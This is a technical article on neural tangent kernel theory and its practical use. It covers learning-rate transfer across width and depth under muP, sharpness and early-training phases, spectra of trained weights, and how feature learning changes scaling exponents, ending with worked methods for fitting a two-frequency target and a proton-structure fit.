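These numbers apply to squared loss and plain gradient descent. Momentum adds a fraction γ of the previous step to each new one, which raises the limit for a fixed kernel to 2(1 + γ)/λ₁. But it does not extend the lazy regime in the same way. In a ReLU network with γ = 0.9, Lewkowycz and colleagues found that the kernel began to change strongly at a learning rate of about 0.7, a tenth of the critical rate without momentum.

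## Scaling up width and depth without retuning the learning rate

Training a large network can be too expensive to repeat for ten learning rates, so practitioners usually tune the rate on a small network and use the same value on the large one. This works only if the kernel's largest eigenvalue, which limits the learning rate, evolves similarly in both networks. Whether it does depends mainly on the parameterisation.

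### The scaling rules in formulas

Take a residual network with L blocks of width m, whose weights all start as independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. Each block and the output compute

h⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁾ + W⁽ˡ⁾σ(h⁽ˡ⁾) / (√m · L^α)

f = w·σ(h⁽ᴸ⁾) / (γ√m).

A plain network omits the first h⁽ˡ⁾ and the factor L^α. *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (Noci, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) compares three rules for choosing γ, α and the learning rate η. One tunes η₀ on the small network.

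| Rule | γ | Learning rate η | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK parameterisation | 1 | η₀ | 0 |
| μP | √m | η₀m | 0 |
| Depth-μP | √m | η₀m | 1/2 |

These are the rules for gradient descent. Adam's steps do not grow with the gradient, so its learning rate under Depth-μP is η₀/√(mL).

Dividing the output by γ divides the NTK by γ², and the learning rate η₀γ² cancels this factor. At the start, a network therefore learns at the same speed under μP as under the NTK parameterisation. But the weights must move √m times as far under μP to change the output by the same amount, and this extra movement changes the features. The eigenvalues below are those of γ²Θ/n, so the stability limit is η₀ < 2/λ₁ under every rule.

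### Why the kernel freezes under one rule and moves under the other

The linear network from the catapult example shows the difference if we divide its output by γ and give it a nonzero target y. With f for the new output, r = f − y for the error and λ for the rescaled kernel, which again starts near 2, one step of gradient descent gives

f ← f − η₀λr + (γ²/m) η₀²r²f

λ ← λ + (γ²/m) η₀r(η₀λr − 4f).

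Width enters these equations only through γ²/m. Under the NTK parameterisation this factor is 1/m, so the kernel moves less as the network gets wider. Under μP it is 1, and the kernel moves by the same amount at every width.

For small steps, λ² − 4(γ²/m)f² stays constant during training. A network that starts at f = 0 and λ = 2 therefore ends at λ = 2√(1 + γ²y²/m). With y = 3, this gives:

| Width | Final λ, NTK parameterisation | Limit on η₀ | Final λ, μP | Limit on η₀ |
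|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.76 | 0.73 | 6.32 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 2.09 | 0.96 | 6.32 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.01 | 1.00 | 6.32 | 0.32 |

Under μP, the learning-rate limit falls to a third of its initial value during training, but tuning η₀ at width 10 already accounts for this drop. Under the NTK parameterisation, a rate tuned at width 10 is too low at width 1,000.

Noci and colleagues proved the same for several orthogonal inputs. Under μP, the equations of motion do not depend on the width m; only the random starting point does, with a scatter of about 1/√m. The equations do not depend on width under the standard parameterisation either, but the learning rate does not transfer because the initial eigenvalues grow in proportion to m.

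### Sharpness and the best rate at different widths

In 2024 Noci and colleagues trained two-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs (passes through the data). Under μP, the sharpness rose along nearly the same path at every width and levelled off close to 2/η₀, the edge of stability. The best learning rate was also the same at every width. Under the NTK parameterisation, the sharpness rose less in wider networks and the best learning rate changed with width. Noci and colleagues found the same μP result in residual networks on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, and in a small Transformer trained with Adam on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

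Other quantities did depend on width under μP. A three-layer convolutional network of width 4,096 served as a stand-in for the infinite-width limit, and narrower networks were compared with it over ten epochs. In power-law fits against training time t, the gap in the loss grew faster than t^0.6 and the gap in the top NTK eigenvalue grew roughly as t², while the gap in sharpness shrank.

Some of the agreement in sharpness is automatic, because all networks with the same η₀ have the same edge of stability. The timing is more informative, because networks of all widths reached the edge at about the same time under μP, whereas wider networks took longer under the NTK parameterisation. The depth experiments are also informative, because under Depth-μP the sharpness curves matched and the best learning rate transferred even though the deeper networks stayed somewhat below the edge.

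A control experiment trained only the output layer, which kept the kernel fixed at every width. The best learning rate stopped changing only at very large widths, but it still transferred better than when every layer was trained under the NTK parameterisation. A fixed kernel therefore hurts transfer less than one whose movement depends on width.

### Scaling depth

Scaling depth requires the additional factor 1/√L. When Noci and colleagues left it out, the best learning rate in the first epoch fell from 0.53 at depth 3 to 0.068 at depth 24. When they included it, the best rate stayed the same as depth increased in convolutional networks with one layer per residual block.

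The learning rate did not transfer across depth in networks with two layers per block, because under this rule each block becomes lazy internally even though the network as a whole learns features. Their sharpness curves drifted apart during training. Transformer blocks also contain several layers, and transfer across depth was imperfect for vision transformers and for GPT-2, an early language model. For these architectures, a learning rate tuned on a shallow network is a starting point for a short search.

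Warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training, improved transfer where the initial sharpness grew with network size, as in the standard parameterisation and in residual networks without the 1/√L factor. Very long training with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, made transfer slightly worse. Sharpness eventually drops under this loss, and it dropped earlier in wider networks. Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, delayed the drop.

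### What theory proves about the best rate

Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gave the first proof that the best rate converges to a nonzero constant. It covers linear networks of any depth in which only the L hidden weight matrices train. For a single step, the limit has a formula, which in terms of the initial spectrum and the target coefficients is

η = Σ λᵢaᵢ² / Σ λᵢ²aᵢ².

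The kernel's eigenvalues are proportional to the depth L, so the best learning rate falls as 1/L. At width m, the best learning rate differs from its infinite-width limit by at most order 1/√m. In a three-layer example, the difference shrank as 1/√m up to width 1,024 and faster after that.

The best rate for one step can be far too large for a long run. With the eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.001 from the first section and a target entirely in the second mode, the formula gives η = 10, five times the stability limit. For later steps, Hayou proved that the best rate still converges under μP if the limiting loss has a single minimum, but the proof doesn't give a formula or show how fast the rate converges. ReLU networks with 3, 9 and 27 layers behaved the same way under Adam, which the theorem does not cover. *Arithmetic-Mean μP for Modern Architectures* (2025) cites a related proof that, for ReLU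 networks, the critical rate under μP depends on depth but not on width.

The same analysis shows that the best one-step rate tends to zero under the standard parameterisation, as expected, because the kernel grows with width. Under the NTK parameterisation, the kernel converges to a finite limit, so the best one-step rate under the rule given above also stays finite, although it varies with the random initial output. Hayou states that this rate grows without bound, which cannot be right for that rule. Transfer fails at ordinary widths because the kernel's movement during training still changes with width.

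Transfer is not necessarily useful just because the best learning rate converges, since it could converge so slowly that tuning a small network saves nothing. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) constructs synthetic examples in which the best rate converges but transfer saves little. It conjectures that fast transfer also requires a few directions to dominate the training dynamics, and finds such directions in practice with both stochastic gradient descent and Adam.

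### Early training at different depths and widths

One might hope to avoid all this by measuring the initial sharpness λ₁ of each network and setting η = c/λ₁ with the same c everywhere. Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, show why this can fail. They trained fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks with squared loss, in the NTK and standard parameterisations, and recorded how the first steps depend on c, depth and width. As c increases, a network passes through four phases:

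1. The loss and the sharpness both fall from the start.
2. The loss rises at first and then recovers, while the sharpness falls.
3. Both rise at first and then fall.
4. Training diverges.

In wide, shallow networks, the second phase begins near c = 2, the limit for a fixed kernel. In deep or narrow networks, it begins at a much larger c, as two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 show.

| Value of c at which | 5 layers, width 512 | 10 layers, width 128 |
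|---|---|---|
| the loss first rises | 2.8 | 36.8 |
| the sharpness first rises | 5.7 | 39.4 |
| training diverges | 17.1 | 48.5 |

With c = 30, the deep, narrow network trains without any spike in the loss, while the shallow, wide one diverges. At every depth and width, the sharpness after the first phase of training began to drop steeply once c exceeded about 2. In the deep network, nearly all values of c between 2 and 37 therefore change the kernel strongly without causing a spike in the loss.

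The equations for the linear network explain the delay. With y = 0 and the NTK parameterisation, a step multiplies the output by 1 − η₀λ + η₀²f²/m. If η₀λ = 2.5 and λ = 2, the first two terms sum to −1.5, so the loss rises unless f²/m is at least 0.32. At width 2, an initial output of 0.8 prevents the rise. At width 512, the initial output would have to be about 13, which practically never happens.

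The delay thus comes from the random initial output. When Kalra and Barkeshli set that output to zero, either by subtracting it or by starting the last layer's weights at zero, the loss began to rise at the same c for all depths and widths. Under μP, the initial output of wide networks is close to zero, which is a reason to expect more uniform behaviour there, although they did not test μP.

Their diagrams are averages over ten initialisations and apply when depth is small compared with width, up to a depth-to-width ratio of about 1/16 for fully connected networks. At higher ratios, random variation hides the boundaries. With cross-entropy, the results were similar but noisier, and the loss in wide networks began to rise near c = 4 instead of c = 2.

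### The spectrum of trained weights

Wider networks reach a lower loss under μP, so their training has clearly not converged to a limit, but their best learning rate has. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) offers an explanation for this difference based on the spectra of the hidden weight matrices.

At initialisation, the squared singular values of a wide random weight matrix follow the Marchenko–Pastur law and form a continuous bulk. Each training step adds one term per output to the matrix, the outer product of a vector of backward signals and a vector of features. Once these terms are strong enough, a few values leave the bulk and become outliers. Classical theory predicts when this happens for added terms that are independent of the random matrix, but in a trained network the features depend on the initial weights. Lauditi and colleagues derived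 equations that account for this dependence and give the position of every outlier at every step. The computation needed to solve them grows with the cube of the product of the number of steps and the number of outputs.

They applied the equations to deep linear networks whose width, input dimension and number of examples are all of similar size, so that width affects the loss. Under μP, the outlying eigenvalues separated from the bulk at about the same training step at every width, and the top NTK eigenvalue then grew along nearly the same path towards the edge of stability. The largest stable learning rate therefore hardly changed with width. Under the NTK parameterisation, this growth depended strongly on width and disappeared in very wide networks. For linear networks, this explains how the largest stable rate can stay nearly constant while the loss changes with width, since the loss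 depends on the whole spectrum and the stable rate depends mainly on the top eigenvalue.

Residual networks of widths 256 to 2,048 on CIFAR-10 fitted this description. After thousands of steps, a few outliers had moved to almost the same positions at every width, and the bulk had not changed.

Tasks with many outputs did not fit this pattern. In a ResNet-18 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the bulk of the spectrum shifted towards smaller values and developed a right tail. In GPT-style language models with widths from 192 to 1,536, training on 4 billion tokens reshaped the whole spectrum. These models choose among about 50,000 tokens, far more than their width, so training updates can change the matrix in all of its directions.

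The top of the spectrum can still converge in such cases. For a two-layer linear network with abundant data, let ν be its width and χ its number of outputs, both divided by the input dimension. After one step, the largest eigenvalue of its weight spectrum exceeds the infinite-width value by a fraction of about

(1/ν) · [√χ + χ/(γ₀²(1 + √χ))],

where γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. With γ₀ = 1 and as many outputs as inputs, the excess is 15% when the network is ten times as wide as its input. With a hundredth as many outputs it is about 1%. A width that is ample for ten classes may therefore be too small for a large vocabulary. The calculation covers only a single step, so it says little about the end of a language model's training.

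### Do the findings on NTK eigenvalues conflict?

Noci and colleagues found that under μP the top NTK eigenvalues of networks with different widths drift apart, but Lauditi and colleagues found that they don't. The two groups agree about linear networks with squared loss, because the equations of motion that Noci and colleagues derived for them are also independent of width under μP. Noci and colleagues observed the drift in nonlinear convolutional networks trained with cross-entropy.

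The loss function probably explains much of the difference. With squared loss, the sharpness nearly equals the top NTK eigenvalue, so when the sharpness stays at 2/η₀, the eigenvalue does too. With cross-entropy, the sharpness also contains a factor that depends on how confident the predictions are. For two classes this factor is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. It falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. If the sharpness stays at 2/η₀ while the network becomes that confident, the NTK eigenvalue can grow up to 25-fold. Wider networks fit the data faster and become confident sooner, so their NTK eigenvalues should become larger than those of narrower networks even though their sharpness stays the same.

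For the softmax outputs that Noci and colleagues use, this factor approaches 0 as predictions improve. They discount it on the grounds that it approaches 1. A factor approaching 0 would also explain the late drop in sharpness they observed. Repeating the convolutional experiment with squared loss would test this explanation.

The exponent of 2 may also be less dramatic than it sounds, because it describes the absolute gap between two growing eigenvalues, which would widen even if one stayed a constant 5% above the other. Under cross-entropy, sharpness is the quantity to compare across network sizes when choosing a learning rate. Under squared loss, the top NTK eigenvalue also works and takes less computation on a small sample.

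### When feature learning changes the scaling exponent

A transferable learning rate does not say how much a longer run or a larger network will gain. For a fixed kernel with λᵢ = i^(−a) and aᵢ² = i^(−b), the loss falls as t^(−s) with s = (b − 1)/a. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, found that feature learning changes this exponent only if s is below 1, which is exactly when the target lies outside the function space of the initial kernel. The exponent then rises to

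2s/(1 + s).

The model is a two-layer linear network on top of the initial kernel's eigenfunctions. Suppose its loss falls as t^(−q), while a fixed kernel's loss falls as t^(−s). As long as q is below 1, the remaining error keeps the kernel growing like t^(1−q). After t steps the network has learned as much as a fixed kernel would in about t^(2−q) steps, so its loss must fall as t^(−s(2−q)). Equating the two exponents, q = s(2 − q), gives q = 2s/(1 + s). If s is above 1, the error disappears too quickly for the kernel to keep growing, and the exponent remains s, though feature learning can still lower the loss by a constant factor.

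The table applies the formula to the two waves on the circle.

| Target and activation | Exponent, fixed kernel | Exponent, feature learning | Extra steps for a tenfold lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square wave, ReLU | 1/2 | 2/3 | 32 times instead of 100 |
| Square wave, squared ReLU | 1/4 | 2/5 | 320 times instead of 10,000 |
| Triangle wave, ReLU | 3/2 | 3/2 | 4.6 times in both cases |
| Triangle wave, squared ReLU | 3/4 | 6/7 | 15 times instead of 22 |

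The harder the target is for the initial kernel, the more feature learning helps. For a class label that jumps across a boundary in four dimensions, feature learning raises the exponent from 1/5 to 1/3, so reducing the loss tenfold takes 1,000 times as many steps instead of 100,000 times as many. In the limit of very hard targets, the time to learn a mode grows as 1/√λ instead of 1/λ, the same relation Karkada and colleagues measured for single polynomials.

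In this model, feature learning never reverses the ranking of activations, because 2s/(1 + s) increases with s. An activation whose kernel suits the target better is still the better choice when the kernel changes during training, though by a smaller margin. Bordelon and colleagues say this prediction needs more testing.

Feature learning does change how to divide a compute budget. In this model, the loss on hard targets can't fall below about P^(−as), where P is the number of parameters, with or without feature learning. If compute is P times the number of steps, the best P for the square wave under ReLU grows as the 1/3 power of compute with a fixed kernel and as the 2/5 power with feature learning. More of the budget should go into size with feature learning because each training step reduces the loss more.

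The 2024 experiments used fresh data at every step. Fully connected networks with four layers of width 512 followed the predicted exponents closely on the circle, for targets inside and outside the function space. Networks trained on a million generated MNIST-like digits did too. Residual convolutional networks on CIFAR-5m followed the prediction at first and later did better than predicted. The model can only reweight the features that exist at initialisation, a restriction that a network may escape by building new ones.

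More recent models also derive power laws from the data, but through different mechanisms. In *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026), networks with very small initial weights learn features one after another, each in a sudden step. These steps add up to a smooth power law if the features' strengths and growth rates also follow power laws. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) describes a similar sequence as the amount of data grows, in which the network learns each feature once that feature's signal-to-noise ratio passes a threshold. The paper conjectures that Adam faces a higher threshold than the best possible method, but the exponents would be the same if the two thresholds differ only by a constant factor.

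Width can also affect whether the spectrum determines the exponent. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) studies networks too narrow to give every feature its own direction. When features don't have to share directions, the exponent follows from the statistics of the data and the target, but when they do, they mix and are learned together, and the spectrum no longer determines the exponent. An exponent computed from the initial kernel is therefore most reliable for a network wide enough to represent all the features that matter separately, and least reliable for a language model, which has many more features than units.

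## Choosing all the settings for one target: a worked procedure

A network's settings depend on one another, so the order of choosing them matters. The inputs determine the eigenfunctions. The activation, depth and initialisation then determine the eigenvalues, and the width determines how closely a real network follows them. The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate. A change at one step means redoing the steps after it.

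| Step | What to do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Target | Expand it and list the modes that hold almost all of its variance | Half of the data gives different coefficients |
| 2. Inputs and activation | Give every listed mode a large enough eigenvalue | A listed mode has eigenvalue zero, or takes more steps than the budget allows |
| 3. Depth and initialisation | Add layers only if they help the listed modes, and keep the network near criticality | The ratio r moves towards 1 as layers are added, or the loss stalls near its initial value |
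| 4. Width | Widen the network until the predicted training curve hardly varies between seeds | Seeds disagree about the listed modes |
| 5. Learning rate | Start near 1/λ₁ | The loss rises |
| 6. Stopping time | Stop once the network has learned the listed modes | Validation error rises while the training loss still falls |
| 7. Kernel | Recompute it during training | The measured loss leaves the predicted curve |

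### A target with two frequencies

In this example, the inputs are spread evenly over the circle and the target is cos φ + 0.5 cos 8φ. Both terms are eigenfunctions, so the expansion needs no calculation. Frequency 1 has 80% of the variance and frequency 8 has 20%. For most targets, the expansion has to be estimated from data, and estimating weak modes takes many points. With 1,000 random points, the sampling error that Kalvankar calculated almost doubles the apparent strength of frequency 8, so the predicted training time would be about half the actual time.

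For a wide two-layer ReLU network with a trained bias, the formulas for the circle give eigenvalues of 1.108 at frequency 0, 0.703 at frequency 1 and 0.00342 at frequency 8. None is zero, so the network can learn the whole target. A two-layer tanh network without biases could not, because it cannot produce even frequencies. A squared ReLU network with a trained bias could learn the whole target, but it would learn frequency 8 more slowly than the ReLU network.

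If part of the target's shape is known in advance, it can be built into the network. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* multiplies the network's output by fixed powers of z and 1 − z, which describe how the target behaves at the two ends of its range. The smooth tanh or GELU network then only has to learn the remaining factor.

Depth helps this target by a constant factor. Working through the recursion numerically gives the following, with η = 1/λ₁ in each case.

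| Network | Largest eigenvalue | Eigenvalue at frequency 8 | Steps to shrink frequency 8 tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, trained bias | 1.11 | 0.0034 | about 750 |
| 2 hidden layers, no biases | 1.08 | 0.0060 | about 410 |
| 4 hidden layers, no biases | 1.99 | 0.017 | about 270 |

*Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) reports the same flattening, with deep networks learning frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5. It also finds that learning time is inversely proportional to the local data density, so clustered inputs would change the figures in the table. In this example, changing the inputs will help far more than adding layers, so we keep one hidden layer.

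In the scaling used here, the network's initial output has a mean square of about 1, compared with 0.625 for the target, so much of training would go toward removing that output. Subtracting a frozen copy of the initial network avoids this.

The earlier result for a network without a bias suggests that, at width m, the strength of frequency 8 varies between seeds by less than 1.87/√m. With 1,000 units, this bound is 6%, or about 45 of the 750 steps. With 100 random noise-free training points, the threshold c in the test-error formula is about 0.0002, and the fully trained network recovers about 94% of the frequency-8 component.

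The learning rate must stay below 2/1.108, or about 1.8. At η = 0.9, the first term shrinks tenfold in 2 to 3 steps and the second in about 750. The predicted loss is 0.31 at the start, 0.062 after 3 steps, 0.034 after 100 and 0.0006 after 750. If a real run reaches 0.034 long before step 100, its kernel has probably grown along the slow part of the target, and the initial spectrum no longer predicts the rest of training.

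Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, trained a network on a similar target, the sum of two sine waves with frequencies 4 and 14. The network fitted the lower-frequency wave after 50 passes through the data and the whole function after about 22,000. That is about 440 times as many passes, whereas a k² law predicts about 12 times as many, so this run supports the predicted order of learning better than the predicted speed.

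Their measurements on single frequencies are a better test of speed. They recorded how long networks took to reach a 5% error on 1,001 points from the circle. For a two-layer network with biases and 4,000 units, the time grew with frequency k as k^1.94. The exponent was also 1.94 for a network with five hidden layers of 256 units, and 2.11 for a residual network with ten hidden layers. All three are close to the theoretical value of 2, although the two deeper networks were far from infinitely wide.

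If the labels contain noise, the run should stop early. After about 490 steps, only 1% of the target's variance remains to be learned. The plain network learns frequency 8 slowly, and by then it has also fitted most of the noise at frequencies 2 to 7, where this target has no signal. Four methods change the spectrum more directly.

### Fourier features

The simplest remedy is to give the network inputs that already oscillate. Suppose it receives only cos 8φ and sin 8φ. The second term of the target is then a wave of frequency 1 in the angle 8φ, so its eigenvalue rises to 0.703 and its error shrinks tenfold in 2 to 3 steps. But these inputs repeat every 45°, so the network gives the same output at φ and φ + 45°. It therefore cannot produce cos φ, and 80% of the target becomes unlearnable.

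Feeding in both pairs solves this, but the kernel has to be computed again. The ReLU kernel depends only on the cosine u between two inputs of unit length:

κ(u) = [(2u + 1)(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)]/π.

Dividing all four inputs by √2 gives u = (cos θ + cos 8θ)/2 for two points separated by an angle θ. Putting this into κ and averaging against cos kθ gives eigenvalues of about 0.95, 0.34 and 0.34 at frequencies 0, 1 and 8. At η = 1, the frequency-1 and frequency-8 terms both shrink tenfold in about 6 steps. This is about 3 steps more than before for the frequency-1 term and about 740 fewer for the frequency-8 term.

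The eigenvalues must still add up to κ(1) = 3, so the increase at frequency 8 requires decreases at some other frequencies. The eigenvalue at frequency 3 becomes several times smaller, which would matter if the target had a component there. The eigenvalues at frequencies 7 and 9 rise to about 0.07 because the network multiplies its inputs together, so it now fits noise at these frequencies much faster.

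Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues developed this method in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* (2020) for networks that turn a position, such as a pixel's coordinates, into a colour or density. They mapped each position v to pairs cos(2πb·v) and sin(2πb·v) for many frequency vectors b, and derived the composed kernel as above.

They first fitted random one-dimensional signals at 32 points, using a four-layer network with 1,024 units per layer. The inputs contained every frequency j with amplitude 1/jᵖ. A smaller p, which strengthens the high frequencies, always lowered the training loss. The test loss was lowest at p = 1 and rose for smaller p, as the network began to overfit. The fixed-kernel formulas predicted both effects accurately.

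In two or more dimensions there are too many frequencies to include them all, so Tancik and colleagues drew them at random. The test error depended almost entirely on the spread of the distribution they drew from, and hardly on its shape. The network learned fine detail slowly when the spread was too small and overfitted when it was too large. One can therefore tune only the spread, using held-out data. The table gives peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels for networks with 256 frequencies and the best spread for each task. An increase of 10 decibels means a tenfold lower squared error.

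| Task | Plain coordinates | Random Fourier features |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 19.3 | 25.6 |
| Images of text | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Brain scans from simulated MRI data | 26.1 | 34.5 |
| New views of a 3D scene | 22.4 | 25.5 |

Images of text improved most, with a squared error about 16 times lower, as expected given their many sharp edges. Training the frequencies together with the weights did not help, because the frequencies barely moved from their starting values. They are therefore best chosen before training. Tancik and colleagues also found that deeper networks need fewer frequencies, because each extra layer spreads the influence of one frequency over more of its neighbours.

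### An activation for a chosen kernel

Another option is to keep the inputs and design the activation. Simon, Anand and DeWeese (2022), in *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that a network with one hidden layer and no biases can have any kernel of the form

K(u) = a₀ + a₁u + a₂u² + …,

provided that no coefficient is negative and their sum is finite. The activation is

σ(z) = Σ ± √(aₖ/(1 + k)) hₖ(z),

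where hₖ is the k-th Hermite polynomial, scaled to have mean square 1 for a standard Gaussian z. The signs are arbitrary. The proof runs the kernel's power series backwards: a component of size bₖ along hₖ contributes (1 + k)bₖ² to the coefficient of uᵏ, and setting this equal to aₖ gives the activation.

Deeper networks can produce fewer kernels of this form, so a suitable activation function can replace depth entirely in wide, fully connected networks with normalised inputs.

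For the two-frequency target, the kernel needs a linear term for cos φ and enough strength at high even powers of u for cos 8φ. A cosine activation cos(az) has its largest coefficients near the power a², and frequency 8 gets its largest share of a single power of u at about u⁶⁴, so a = 8 is a natural choice. The formulas of Simon and colleagues then give the activation

0.57z + 0.32 cos 8z

eigenvalues of about 0.33 at frequency 0, 0.32 at frequency 1 and 0.20 at frequency 8. At η = 3, both terms shrink tenfold within 3 steps. However, the other even frequencies up to 8 become at least as fast, and the odd ones above 1 disappear. The activation also bends sharply, so the network would need to be much wider than a ReLU network to stay lazy.

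Simon and colleagues checked the theorem on seven kernels with networks of width 262,144, and the measured kernels were close to the intended ones. Training was harder, because networks with polynomial activations generally diverged. Low-degree polynomials also fit the sharp peak of ReLU kernels badly. The researchers therefore imitated a ReLU network with four hidden layers by using the sum of a shifted ReLU, a cosine and a straight line as the activation, and tuned the constants until the kernels agreed.

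They trained the imitation on 800 wines described by 11 chemical measurements, at width 4,096. Its training and test errors closely followed those of the deep network throughout, and it fitted the data many times faster than a ReLU network with one hidden layer. It also predicted better than the deep network with the same number of parameters. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images the curves still agreed well, but the saving in parameters disappeared because the first weight matrix is so large. With inputs of unequal length, which the theorem does not cover, agreement was poor on one of two datasets.

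Simon and colleagues' second test was the parity problem, where the network must predict whether the number of +1s among 11 entries is odd. Flipping any entry changes the answer, so a kernel that favours smooth functions gives the wrong prediction. They chose a sine activation to get an odd kernel that falls off quickly. They trained on half of the 2,048 possible inputs.

| Network | Test error | Test accuracy |
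|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 4 hidden layers | 2.82 | 29% |
| 10 sin 6z, 1 hidden layer | 0.67 | 82% |
| ½ sin 6z, 1 hidden layer | 0.02 | 100% |
| Expected from an ideal odd kernel | 0.5 | 75% |

The two sine networks have the same kernel apart from a factor of 400, which a change of learning rate can cancel. Fixed-kernel theory therefore cannot explain why only the smaller one solved the problem. Feature learning is the likely reason, because multiplying a network's output by a large constant makes it lazier, though Simon and colleagues leave the question open. They used the kernel to find a good activation, but chose the constants 10, ½ and 6 after some experimentation.

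### Training in stages

A third method is to train a plain network until it learns the easy part of the target, then train a new network on the residual. For the two-frequency target, ten steps with plain inputs remove the first term almost completely and leave 97% of the second. A Fourier transform of the residual has a single peak at frequency 8, so a second network that receives only cos 8φ and sin 8φ can fit it in a few steps. These inputs made 80% of the target unlearnable for a single network, but here the first network has already learned almost all of that part. The prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs.

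Ng, Wang and Lai (2024), in *Spectrum-Informed Multistage Neural Network*, use this method to reach very high precision. At each stage they do the following:

1. Divide the residual by its root mean square, so that the new network has a target of ordinary size.
2. Compute the residual's Fourier transform and pick its strongest frequencies.
3. Start the first layer of the new network with cosine units that have these frequencies, phases and amplitudes.
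4. Train the network and subtract its output from the residual.

An earlier version of multistage training multiplied all first-layer weights by a single factor based on the dominant frequency. Its error reached the limit of 64-bit arithmetic in one dimension but not in two. On a simple function of two variables, three stages of that version left an error of about 10⁻⁸, while the new initialisation left about 10⁻¹³ after the same number of training iterations. Ng and colleagues also fitted one snapshot of a simulated turbulent flow on a grid of 512 × 512 points, and the error approached 10⁻¹⁶ after four stages.

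Much of the method's success comes from the Fourier transform. About 131,000 cosine waves would reproduce the snapshot exactly without any training, and the first layer of each later stage had 10,000. The method also assumes exact data on a regular grid. With noisy data, the residual soon consists mostly of noise, and every further stage would fit that noise. When the residual's Fourier transform has no clear peak, that is a good sign to stop adding stages.

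### Changing the eigenvalues directly

Geifmann, Barzilai and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Inductive Bias of Wide Neural Networks*, leave the network alone and change the training step. They multiply the residual r by an n × n matrix S before computing the gradient:

θ ← θ − (η/n) JᵀSr.

The errors then evolve with ΘS/n in place of Θ/n. If S has the same eigenvectors as Θ and eigenvalues g(λᵢ)/λᵢ, the error in each mode evolves as if the mode's eigenvalue were g(λᵢ). This works for almost any positive function g. For the two-frequency target, S could multiply the error at frequency 8 by 205 and leave the rest unchanged. Both terms would then shrink tenfold in 2 to 3 steps.

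Most other preconditioning methods multiply the gradient by a matrix with one row per parameter. S has one row per training example, so it is much smaller for a wide network, and you need to compute it only once. For 50,000 examples it still takes 20 gigabytes.

Geifman and colleagues proved that a wide enough network follows these modified dynamics if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the sum of the smallest and largest eigenvalues of ΘS/n. They also proved that in the infinite-width limit, training to the end gives the same predictions on new inputs as ordinary gradient descent. This is because every step still combines the same n gradients, so S changes the path of training but not the final function. Fourier features and new activations change both.

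This helps only if the original kernel already generalises well but learns slowly. Basri and colleagues give an example of a kernel that suits its target badly. They trained a network without biases on 51 points from the wave cos 3φ, which such a network cannot represent. It fitted every point with a mixture of even frequencies but was wildly wrong between them. Speeding up learning for the small eigenvalues would only produce this bad fit sooner.

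Noise causes a similar problem, because early stopping no longer protects against it when all components are learned at the same speed. Rounding errors are another reason to choose a g that leaves the smallest eigenvalues unchanged. There is also less experimental evidence than for Fourier features, since Geifman and colleagues demonstrated the speed-up only on synthetic data.

The table compares the options for the two-frequency target.

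| Method | Learning rate | Steps to shrink frequency 1 tenfold | Steps to shrink frequency 8 tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inputs | 0.9 | 3 | about 750 |
| Only cos 8φ and sin 8φ | 0.9 | never | 3 |
| Both pairs of inputs | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Activation 0.57z + 0.32 cos 8z | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Two stages | 0.9 | 3 | 3, in the second stage |
| Preconditioning | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |

For low-dimensional inputs, Fourier features are the best first choice because they have the strongest evidence and need only one extra setting. Training in stages suits problems where the data are exact and the error must be very small. An engineered activation makes more sense when the inputs have too many dimensions for listing frequencies to be practical, but a simple property of the target is known, such as that it is odd.

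### A fit of the proton's structure

*The proton structure one mode at a time* (Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway, 2026) applies most of these checks to a realistic problem. The networks estimate eight parton distributions as functions of x, the fraction of the proton's momentum that a constituent carries. The dataset has 2,968 points from experiments that scatter particles off protons. The researchers replaced the measured values with values computed from known distributions, plus realistic noise, so they could compare each fit with the known distributions.

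The main network has two tanh layers, of 25 and 20 units, and a linear layer of 8 outputs, with 763 parameters in total. It receives both x and log x because the distributions vary over many orders of magnitude in x. Chiefa and colleagues multiplied its outputs by fixed powers of x and 1 − x. They trained 120 copies, each with its own noise and initial weights, using full-batch gradient descent for 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

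The experiments measure only weighted sums of the distributions, so the learning speeds depend on both the NTK and a matrix M that describes how precisely the data determine each direction. A combined mode with eigenvalue h has a learning time of 1/(2ηh) steps, where the 2 appears because the loss has no factor of ½. A mode is learned quickly only if the network can change easily in that direction and the data determine it well.

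Late in training, the network had about 106 modes with nonzero eigenvalues, and their learning times covered 14 orders of magnitude. Chiefa and colleagues froze the kernel at step 15,000 and used it to calculate the fit at different times.

| Steps | Modes learned | Calculated fit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | main shape of the largest distribution |
| 700 | 17 | closer to the truth |
| 20,000 | 30 | all eight distributions correct within their uncertainties |
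| 10 million | many more | much worse for all eight |

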